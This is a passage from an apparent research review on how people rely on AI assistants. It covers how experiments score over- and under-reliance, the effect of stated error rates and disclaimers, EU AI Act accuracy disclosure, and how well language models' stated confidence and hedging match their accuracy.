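*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a more direct test, a card game played by 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red and could revise their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards players saw. Among players who started with the worse guess, those in the better-aligned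 groups switched to the better one more often, by at least 15 percentage points. However, these groups had also seen different evidence. When the researchers kept the cards the same and recalibrated only the AI's confidence figures, players improved by about 2 points, so the benefit of realignment alone may be small.

Alignment might also help people learn how to use an assistant. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) show in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that with perfect alignment, a person needs to learn only one cut-off in the assistant's confidence for each level of her own. If she has three levels of confidence and the assistant has ten, she needs to learn 3 cut-offs instead of 30 combinations. Their analysis assumes that she finds out the truth after every decision, which many users never do.

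### How experiments score reliance

According to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), research on overreliance on language models mainly measures outcomes, such as whether users made mistakes because they believed false answers. Experimenters seldom ask whether participants followed a sensible rule for when to check an answer.

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered by themselves, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. Raees and Papangelis describe three views of how to score the results. Ten studies took the *traditional* view, ten the *appropriateness* view and two the *dominance* view. The same behaviour can get quite different labels:

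| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |

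The appropriateness view has two main measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people abandon a wrong first answer for correct advice, and *relative self-reliance* is how often they keep a right first answer despite incorrect advice. Researchers who take the dominance view ask whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. They count it as overreliance even when the AI persuades someone to adopt a correct answer, though they consider that overreliance beneficial.

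All three views penalise a user who sensibly accepts every answer, as our user should with \$20 at stake and no signal. The traditional view counts each of her 4 errors in 100 as overreliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes only cases where the participant first disagreed with the AI, and measures overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that the participant switched to. Our user would score 100%, the worst possible result. Someone who accepted every answer from an assistant that was wrong 40 times in 100 would get the same score, although a \$1.50 check would save that person \$7.20 per answer.

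Other measures favour accepting everything. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), "appropriate reliance" is the share of all trials in which people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. Our user would score 96%. The experiment tested whether explanations and more detailed advice helped people using an AI that was right 75% of the time. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the plainest advice to 66.9% with the most detailed, but only because people followed the AI more often. They got no better at telling good advice from bad. Overall, they overrode 39% of the incorrect advice and 28% of the correct advice. Someone who followed the AI every time would have scored 75%, higher than the average in every group.

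Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the usual way of judging reliance on AI *outcome-graded*, because it depends on whether the AI turns out to be right. They object that if two borrowers submit identical loan applications and get the same AI prediction, but one repays and the other defaults, the lender's reliance counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time acts appropriately in accepting an answer from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even if that answer turns out to be wrong.

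Fok and Weld also point out that good reliance scores don't guarantee good results. In their example, Avery and Blake sort images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, so their reliance on it is nearly flawless. But using the AI raises Avery's accuracy from 80% to 82%, and Blake's from 50% to only 55%.

Strategy-graded reliance is the better standard for our user, but it leaves out effort. If she could get 98% of deadlines right by working them out herself, she would gain \$1.00 per answer over following the assistant, with \$50 at stake. But if working one out cost \$1.50 of her time, she would do better to follow the assistant, even though that is overreliance by Fok and Weld's definition. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) formalises this situation, also classes her choice as overreliance, and proposes a bonus for people who decide independently.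 That makes sense if somebody else bears the cost of her mistakes, but if she bears it all herself, the bonus would reward her for spending \$1.50 of her time to gain \$1.00.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. It defines a person's *reliance level* as how often she follows the AI when it disagrees with her. She overrelies if her level is higher than the rational decision-maker's. If she can't tell the assistant's errors from its right answers, and it is more likely to be right than she is, the rational choice is to follow it every time. She is not overrelying if she does this, even if some of the answers turn out to be wrong.

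Their framework also separates two ways of losing. Take 100 questions on which the user and the assistant disagree and one of them is right:

- On 25 questions about local rules, she is right 15 times and the assistant 10.
- On the other 75, the assistant is right 70 times and she is right 5.

A rational person would trust herself on local rules and the assistant on everything else. She would get 85 answers right, with a reliance level of 75%. If she followed the assistant every time, she would get 80 right. The 5 she loses are *reliance loss*, which comes from relying too much or too little. If she instead followed the assistant on 75 questions picked at random, her reliance level would be the ideal 75%, but she would get only 65 right on average, fewer than if she had accepted every answer. The 20 she loses are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the assistant on the wrong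 questions.

Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reanalyse an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's advice had not improved results, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it too much, but this accounted for very little of the gap between their results and the benchmark, which was the best a rational person could have done. Nearly all of the gap came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The main version of the benchmark probably exaggerates the gap, because it assumes a rational person could have worked out the answer to every question in the data. A more conservative version, which groups similar questions together, supported the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should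 help people recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong, rather than try to adjust their overall trust in it.

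## Whether telling people the error rate changes their reliance

In the experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people lost most by following the AI on the wrong questions. A published error rate can't correct that, because it is the same for every question, but it can help people decide how much to rely on an assistant overall. If our user has \$50 at stake, and a two-minute check costs her \$1.50 and catches nine errors in ten, she should check when the assistant gets more than about 3.3 answers in 100 wrong. She should therefore check if the published rate is 4 in 100 and accept the answer if it is 2. She should also check at 10 or 30 in 100, so even a large change in the rate need not change what she does.

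People can learn about an assistant's errors by reading a stated error rate, seeing the assistant make mistakes, or reading a general notice that it "can make mistakes". Some experiments combine these, which makes it hard to tell which of them had an effect.

### Seeing an automated aid make mistakes

Much of the evidence predates today's assistants and comes from studies of automated aids that give one of two verdicts. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer program also gave a verdict on each photograph.

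In one study, the students saw the program's answer before giving their own. The program was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the students learned about its reliability early on. The students were wrong on 27% of the photographs the program got wrong and 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that the students were more likely to follow the program when it was wrong than to ignore it when it was right, whatever its reliability. The photographs the program got wrong may have been harder for people, which would explain some of the difference. The researchers suggest that reliability might have mattered more if the students had received information about it throughout the task.

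In other studies, the students answered first and then saw the program's verdict. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the program's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had just learned that the program had far outperformed them, 81% chose their own answers. Nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment explained that they trusted the program less than they trusted themselves.

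Similar students therefore relied on the program too much in one setting and too little in another. One difference was whether they had already committed to an answer. Our user has no answer of her own when she asks about the deadline, so she is more like the students who saw the verdict first.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), by some of the same researchers, reports three more studies with the camouflaged soldier. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted. An explanation can be useful if it helps people recognise errors. If our user learns that the assistant sometimes uses old council pages and can see the date of the page it used, she can judge the 28-day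 answer better. Without the date, the explanation only makes an error seem less alarming.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to 2015 work by Dietvorst and others, and describes people as punishing a tool more harshly than a human adviser, even for minor mistakes. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

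Not everyone reacts this way. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could run each part by hand or automatically, but they rarely switched during a session, even after a failure.

Giving up on an assistant after one mistake can be reasonable for a user who knows little about it. Suppose she thinks its error rate is equally likely to be 4% or 20%. If its first answer is wrong, the probability that the rate is 20% rises from 50% to 83%. But if she knows that an honest certifier found 40 errors in 1,000 similar questions, one more error should raise her estimate only from 4.0% to 4.1%. A credible error rate should therefore keep people from overreacting to a single mistake.

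### When an unreliable aid stops helping

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier studies and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one when the aid is less than about 70% accurate. A later experiment in Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* fits this estimate. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's performance, but an aid that was right 60% of the time did not.

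Our assistant is well above that limit, but the limit isn't a general rule for deciding which aids to use. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, points out that Wickens and Dixon did not consider whether people could check an aid's output against other information. Someone who can check it easily may benefit from an aid that would harm someone who can't.

Schuler's analysis of 22 studies found that people respond to an aid's accuracy when they can check it. They more often followed accurate aids without checking, and they checked more when the aid performed worse. In most of these tasks, people could learn how accurate the aid was from the results of many trials. A user who never finds out whether the deadlines she was given were right can't learn this way, so a stated error rate matters more to her.

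### Which number to state

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied an aid that helps soldiers tell friends from enemies. According to Schuler, it was always right when it identified a friend, but a target it labelled "unknown" could be a friend, an enemy or neutral. Participants had either no aid or one that was 67% or 80% reliable. Some of those with an aid learned its *predictive value*, the chance that a given verdict is right, and they relied on the aid more appropriately than those who didn't.

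Bagheri and Jamieson had less success in 2004 when they told people a different figure, how often an aid in a flight simulator detected the problems that occurred. These people performed no better than people in an earlier study who had received no figure. The choice of figure may have mattered, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

Suppose an assistant examines 1,000 parking fines, of which 40 are invalid. It flags 30 of the invalid fines, but it also flags 30 valid ones.

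| What the maker could report | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that are wrong | 4% |
| Share of invalid fines that it flags | 75% |
| Share of flagged fines that are really invalid | 50% |
| Share of unflagged fines that are really valid | 99% |

All four figures are accurate, but a motorist needs the third if the assistant has flagged her fine. If she knows only that the assistant is wrong 4 times in 100, she will greatly overestimate her chance of winning an appeal.

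She could work out the third figure from the others if she also knew how many fines are invalid, but people find such calculations difficult. Schuler describes a 1998 study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to work out the chance that a patient with a positive test had the disease. They succeeded in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. So "Of 60 fines flagged, 30 were invalid" is probably better than a list of percentages, though the physicians still failed in more than half of cases when given counts.

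### Changing the stated rate while the aid stays the same

The clearest way to test whether stated accuracy changes reliance is to vary the stated figure while keeping the aid the same. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. They asked 94 people to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Each person completed four blocks of 48 pairs, one without help and three with an AI's verdicts. Throughout each AI block, the screen showed a statement that the AI's accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. The same AI produced all the verdicts, and it was right about 93% of the time.

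Performance did not differ significantly between any two of the stated accuracies, whether the AI was right or wrong. The figures should have made a large difference, because people commonly get 10% to 20% of such pairs wrong even in good conditions. An AI with 95% accuracy would therefore be better than most people, and one with 70% accuracy would be worse.

In the broader statistical model, there were hints that people followed the AI less when told it was 70% accurate. They did slightly worse when it was right and were harmed less when it was wrong. But only 14 pairs came with wrong advice, so the experiment is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one, which it could easily have missed.

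Schuler reports that Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) ran a longer study, in which they gave people correct or incorrect statements about an aid's reliability before a simulated warehouse job that lasted two or four days. The aid was right 75% of the time. People followed it more as they gained experience, but the statements did not affect how much they followed it.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed, and measured how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Both affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the observed accuracy. That dependence is partly reasonable. If an assistant with a published error rate of 4 in 100 gets 10 of a user's first 20 questions wrong, she should suspect that the test didn't cover questions like hers.

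A stated error rate could also help people learn faster without changing what they eventually do. In Schuler's experiments, participants who were told about an aid's reliability adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who weren't. This would help new users most, because they have seen few answers.

### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether the wording of an error rate matters. In the first experiment, 175 students pretended to be doctors and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells, which they could do well without help. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong on 10 of them, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. One group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that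 80% were correct, and the third received no figure. The students then diagnosed 25 more pictures without the AI.

| Information about the AI | Errors on the 40/60 pictures with the AI | Errors on the 40/60 pictures afterwards | Students' estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| None | 29% | 19% | 22% |

The students who read about errors followed the fewest wrong recommendations and did as well as the others on the remaining pictures. The warning therefore reduced overreliance without obviously increasing underreliance.

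The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, so this experiment does not fully support Vicente and Matute's conclusion that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. In the detailed comparisons, the only groups that differed significantly were "20% wrong" and no information, and only in the second half of the assisted pictures. Vicente and Matute also discuss an experiment by Kim and Song, who found no difference between the two wordings. People given either figure trusted the AI less and accepted its advice less often than people given neither.

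The AI's true error rate was 17%. The students with no information gave the closest estimates of it, but they also followed the AI's wrong recommendations most often. So people's trust in an AI can be fairly well calibrated, in that they know roughly how often it errs, and they can still fail to use that knowledge when deciding whether to rely on it.

The experiment also differs from the parking case in how the answer can be checked. The students could see the correct answer by looking carefully at the picture, so a warning could help just by making them do that. Our user can't tell whether "28 days" is right by looking at it, so a warning can help her only if it makes her open the council's website.

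Stating an error rate can also raise trust. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had people look for mines in sonar images with the help of an automated system. Participants who knew the system's false-alarm rate trusted it more, and they trusted it no less when the rate was high than when it was low. This seems to conflict with Kim and Song's result, but a stated rate should lower trust among people who expected better and raise it among people who expected worse. It is more worrying that the size of the rate made no difference, because if disclosure raises trust whatever the number is, it can make people more trusting of a bad system.

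### What people will pay to use a tool that makes errors

Anthis and colleagues measured reliance with money. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant saw ten sketches, each with an imaginary user's instructions, and earned 10 cents for every correct guess about whether the tool would draw the diagram correctly. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, depending on the group, and these were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results, including the error rate.

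In the second part, participants wrote the instructions themselves. For each new diagram, they bid for the chance to use the tool and win \$0.50 if it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least as high paid that price and attempted the task. It was best to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth, because a higher bid could make them pay too much and a lower one could make them miss a good price. Participants didn't see how their own diagrams turned out until the end, so they couldn't learn from the results.

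The table compares average bids with the average winnings a person could expect if the error rate on her own tasks matched the one she had seen.

| Error rate shown | Mean bid | Expected winnings | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | \$0.27 | \$0.45 | \$0.18 |
| 30% | \$0.24 | \$0.35 | \$0.11 |
| 50% | \$0.21 | \$0.25 | \$0.04 |

Bids fell as the error rate rose, and both decreases were statistically significant. But bids fell by only 6 cents, while expected winnings fell by 20 cents. People bid close to the full value of a tool that failed half the time, but much less than the value of one that failed one time in ten. If we take these figures at face value, the main mistake was undervaluing the more reliable tool.

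The comparison is rough because people might have thought their own instructions would be worse than those in the demonstration. If they expected to spoil one attempt in five, the expected winnings would fall by 16 cents instead of 20. They might also have disliked gambling or the effort of writing instructions. But effort should have lowered every bid by about the same amount, so it can't explain why the shortfall is so much larger for the better tool.

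Ten demonstrations are also a small sample, so one failure in ten doesn't prove a 10% error rate. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely would expect the tool to succeed 83% of the time after seeing one failure and 50% of the time after seeing five. Using the tool would therefore be worth about 17 cents less to them after five failures than after one. Firmer initial expectations would make the difference smaller still. A 6-cent difference would be reasonable for someone who gave their initial opinion as much weight as 23 demonstrations. That seems like a lot for a tool they had never used, but the bids alone don't prove that people were irrational.

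The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a stated rate from the effect of seeing errors, because every participant who saw a percentage had just watched the ten attempts behind it. A person who reads "90% accurate" on a website has less information and might respond even less.

Anthis and colleagues expected people to bid less after failures on simple diagrams than after failures on complex ones, because failures on simple tasks are more surprising. The mean bids were \$0.23 for simple diagrams and \$0.25 for complex ones, which was not a significant difference. Failures on simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them, so their attitudes changed somewhat more than their behaviour. The researchers suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors if it is easy to learn. The bids were averaged over all the tasks, so the means don't show whether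 people bid more for the kinds of diagram the tool had drawn correctly, which is how they would gain most from noticing the pattern.

### "Can make mistakes"

Most people who use an assistant see only a short notice that it can make mistakes, not an error rate. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on whether people notice false answers while using AI for a task. They found that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for a company to adopt, have the weakest and most mixed effects.

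In one of the studies they reviewed, by Kıyak and others, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and some of them saw the familiar warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The warning did not change how much of the advice they took. In another study, by Spearing and others, information about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

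Bo and others gave participants a language model's advice on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. Some participants saw a disclaimer, some saw highlighting in the advice, and some received advice that implied an answer without stating it. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more good advice. For our user, that would mean ignoring some correct deadlines to avoid a few wrong ones. With an assistant that is right 96 times in 100, this would leave her worse off unless the warning led her to check answers instead of discarding them.

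People may have good reason not to change their reliance after reading a general notice that an assistant can make mistakes. Those who already know this learn nothing from the notice, and those who know the error rate already have more information than it contains. The notice could still work as a reminder, but it is the same whether the question is about film trivia or a legal deadline, so it doesn't help people decide when to check an answer.

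Blanchard and colleagues write that most studies can't show at which step a warning fails. They distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer might need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. People who ignore a warning may not have read it, or may have read it but had no practical way to check the answer.

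General warnings worked better in Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments, which again used pictures of tissue. A message about possible errors and biases made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But in the third experiment, people helped by the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone, so the warning removed only part of the harm. Warnings may work better in the tissue task than in medical diagnosis because anyone who looks at the picture again can see the right answer.

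Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed people videos of up to five minutes instead of a short notice. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In a follow-up study with 604 people, the video about machines made participants less likely to rely on answers that were logically inconsistent. However, an answer such as "28 days" lacks the visible sign of error that an inconsistent answer has.

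Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argued that disclaimers can make people overconfident. The study collected 378 ratings from 52 people, most of them highly educated. They read short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in small type, in bold type or in a banner at the top, or with no disclaimer. One participant said the disclaimer increased confidence in the information by making the AI seem aware of its limitations.

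The evidence for overconfidence is thin. Participants only rated their trust and the disclaimer's influence, and they neither had to act on the advice nor had a chance to check it. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on its reported influence. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.40 for those who saw the bold version, so the ratings probably don't measure the effect of disclaimers. The participant's remark is still worth following up, since it resembles what Knocton and colleagues found when they disclosed false-alarm rates.

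More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and others in which reading descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. For our assistant, such a warning might be that it gets 31 in 100 questions about recent court rulings wrong but only 1 in 100 about common facts. A user could act on that, because she can usually tell which kind of question she is asking. The evidence is limited, and none of the studies in the review compared error-prone topics with safer ones in the same experiment.

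### Legal duties to declare accuracy

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to publish more than a general notice. Under Article 15, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant for. Providers who take these requirements seriously will have to publish something closer to the specific warnings that Cabrera and others tested than to a single average.

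As adopted, the Act was to apply to most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026, and to those built into products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. EU institutions have since moved to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

These duties probably wouldn't help our user. An assistant that answers a motorist's question about a parking fine is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even for systems that do, the instructions are for the *deployer*, the organisation or professional that uses the system. People who use AI for personal purposes don't count as deployers under the Act. A hospital would receive the declared accuracy of a diagnostic system, but its patients might never see it. Its doctors might not either unless the hospital passed it on, although the Act requires that the people who oversee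 such a system be able to understand its limits.

Even if the figure reaches the person making the decision, the experiments suggest it would have a modest effect at best. Kokje and colleagues kept the stated accuracy on the screen throughout and found no significant difference between 95% and 70%. A number that someone read in a manual months ago is likely to have less effect. But these experiments used students and online volunteers on short tasks, and a trained professional who works with one system every day might use the figure better.

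A declared error rate could have more influence through organisations than through individual users. An advice centre could use it to decide which assistant to buy and when staff must look up a deadline themselves. If a wrong deadline would cost the client \$50, the centre could require a check when the declared rate is 4 in 100 and drop the requirement if a better assistant lowers the rate to 2 in 100. Staff could then follow a sensible rule without remembering the rate. The centre would need the rate for questions like those its clients ask, and would have to review the rule whenever the maker changed the model.

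Organisations also have a reason to do this because they may be held liable for mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. If courts treat disclaimers the same way, a company that puts "can make mistakes" under every answer will still have to pay for some mistakes, and may find it cheaper to check the most important answers before customers see them.

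## How well an assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy

Unlike a published error rate, an assistant's stated confidence can vary from one answer to the next. If the user asks how sure the assistant is that she has 28 days, it might reply "90%". That figure would help her decide whether to look up the rule if the assistant's confidence is well calibrated.

### Four signals of confidence

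*Token probabilities* are the probabilities that a model computes for each token, or fragment of text. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Free text is harder because the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "28 days" and "four weeks". Researchers can also show the model an answer, ask whether it is true and read off the probability of the word "true", a method called P(True).

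*Agreement* is how often a model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, and the disagreement showed that it was guessing. But when they asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1.

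Anyone can ask an assistant for its *verbalized confidence*, either as a percentage or as a phrase from a list, such as seven options from "very low" to "very high". Most users instead see *unprompted hedges*, which researchers measure by having people read the answers and classify the wording.

An assistant's stated confidence can differ from the probabilities that produced its answer, because the stated figure is also generated text and nothing forces the two to match. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared them on medical questions with the correct option removed. A small Llama 3 model's stated confidence averaged 97%, but its token probability for the chosen option averaged only 28%, barely above the 25% of an even split between four options. For GPT-4o the figures were close, at 86% and 88%.

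Token probabilities can also be misleading. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model has already written "therefore the answer is C" in its reasoning, the probability of C will be high whatever doubts came earlier. In the three models where the two signals could be compared, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found P(True) better calibrated than stated percentages in all six chat models tested. That study asked about every option, including the wrong ones, whereas Michael and colleagues looked only at the option the model preferred.

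### Overconfidence and difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They tended to be overconfident on law-school logic puzzles, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, every model except the smallest was underconfident.

Those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers designed a test in which only the difficulty changes. The test gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model then guesses the age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real chance is calculated from US life tables. The models stated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the real chance was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20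 years, when the real chance was 92.0%.

The real chance therefore rose by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the *hard–easy effect*. Michael and colleagues' explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model whose stated confidence stays near 80% will be overconfident on questions where it scores 60% and underconfident on those where it scores 95%. The overall gap between 88% and 79% thus depends partly on how many hard questions the researchers included.

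When the assistant tells our user it is 90% confident, that figure could be too low for a common fact and much too high for an obscure local deadline, even if the assistant looks well calibrated across all questions together.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better than other models on the life-expectancy test. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5%, against a real chance of 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% against a real chance of 52.8%. The correlation between stated confidence and real chance was also higher for the reasoning models, at 0.94 compared with 0.48.

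### Differences between models and tasks

Newer models still vary widely in calibration. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked ten models for an answer and a probability on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, and several others were strongly overconfident. Eight models also answered 1,000 questions with images from a similar test, MMMU-Pro, and all eight were overconfident on average. Even Sonnet 5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and the largest gap was 59.6.

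More confident answers were still generally more accurate, so the stated confidence was of some use. The researchers showed this by estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which was 80.5%, from 200 checked answers. When they sampled from each confidence level in proportion to the number of answers at that level, the typical error was 2.46 points, slightly less than the 2.8 or so expected from sampling at random.

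Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again.

| Model | Stated confidence, ordinary questions | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Stated confidence, correct option removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
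| GPT-5 | 81% | 83% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 78% | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 71% | 87% | 37% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 91% | 75% | 97% | 16% |
| Mistral (7B) | 99% | 50% | 100% | 24% |

GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on ordinary questions. When the correct option was removed, its confidence fell by 12 points, but it still chose a wrong option four times in five. The test is somewhat unfair, because a question can contain plenty of information even when the right answer is missing from the list. It would have been better to offer "None of these" as an option. Even so, high confidence in one of the remaining answers was a mistake.

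The researchers also criticise the models for staying confident when warned that a question might be missing details. This criticism is weaker because the warnings did not change the questions and barely affected accuracy, so a well-calibrated model should have kept about the same confidence.

### How the request affects the figure

A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the same answer sometimes in the model's own turn of the conversation and sometimes in the user's. The six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) gave higher confidence when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for verbal phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias,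 with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

The models' confidence figures were also inconsistent. Only one of the four options could be right, so confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to be the user's.

The researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's own before asking the model how confident it is. Our user could do this by opening a new conversation and asking, "I think I have 28 days to appeal. How likely is that to be right?" In the multiple-choice test, three of the four options were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The method also helped on questions without listed options, which is better evidence that it works. However, lower confidence figures do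 not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

Asking a model about something other than its confidence may be more useful. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate several things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, their ability and the effort the task took. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On standard tasks, each model's best rating predicted failure better than its confidence by an average of 0.10 AUROC for proprietary models and 0.08 for open ones. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results.

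### Hedges that nobody asked for

Most users never ask for a confidence figure, so they depend on the assistant to signal doubt unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how well five open-weight models do this by asking them 142 factual questions, first in complete form and then with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

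The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge such as "I think" or "might", ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong (AUROC 0.56).

These figures may make the models look worse than they are. The researchers counted answers with milder qualifiers, such as "likely", as unhedged. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and used the lowest available reasoning settings.

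Suppose our assistant hedged at the same rates. Of 1,000 answers, about 10 of the 40 wrong ones and 107 of the 960 right ones would be hedged. A hedged answer would then be wrong 8.5% of the time and an unhedged one 3.4% of the time. With the same two-minute check as before, the user should check only the hedged answers if between about \$20 and \$49 were at stake. She should accept all answers below that range and check all of them above it.

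Her question resembles the incomplete ones, since she asked how long she had to appeal without naming her council. When a detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on complete questions. Yet they hedged these wrong answers about as often as other wrong answers. Only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. An assistant that said "28 days, assuming your fine is from the city council" would have told her what to check.

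### Why scoring rewards guessing

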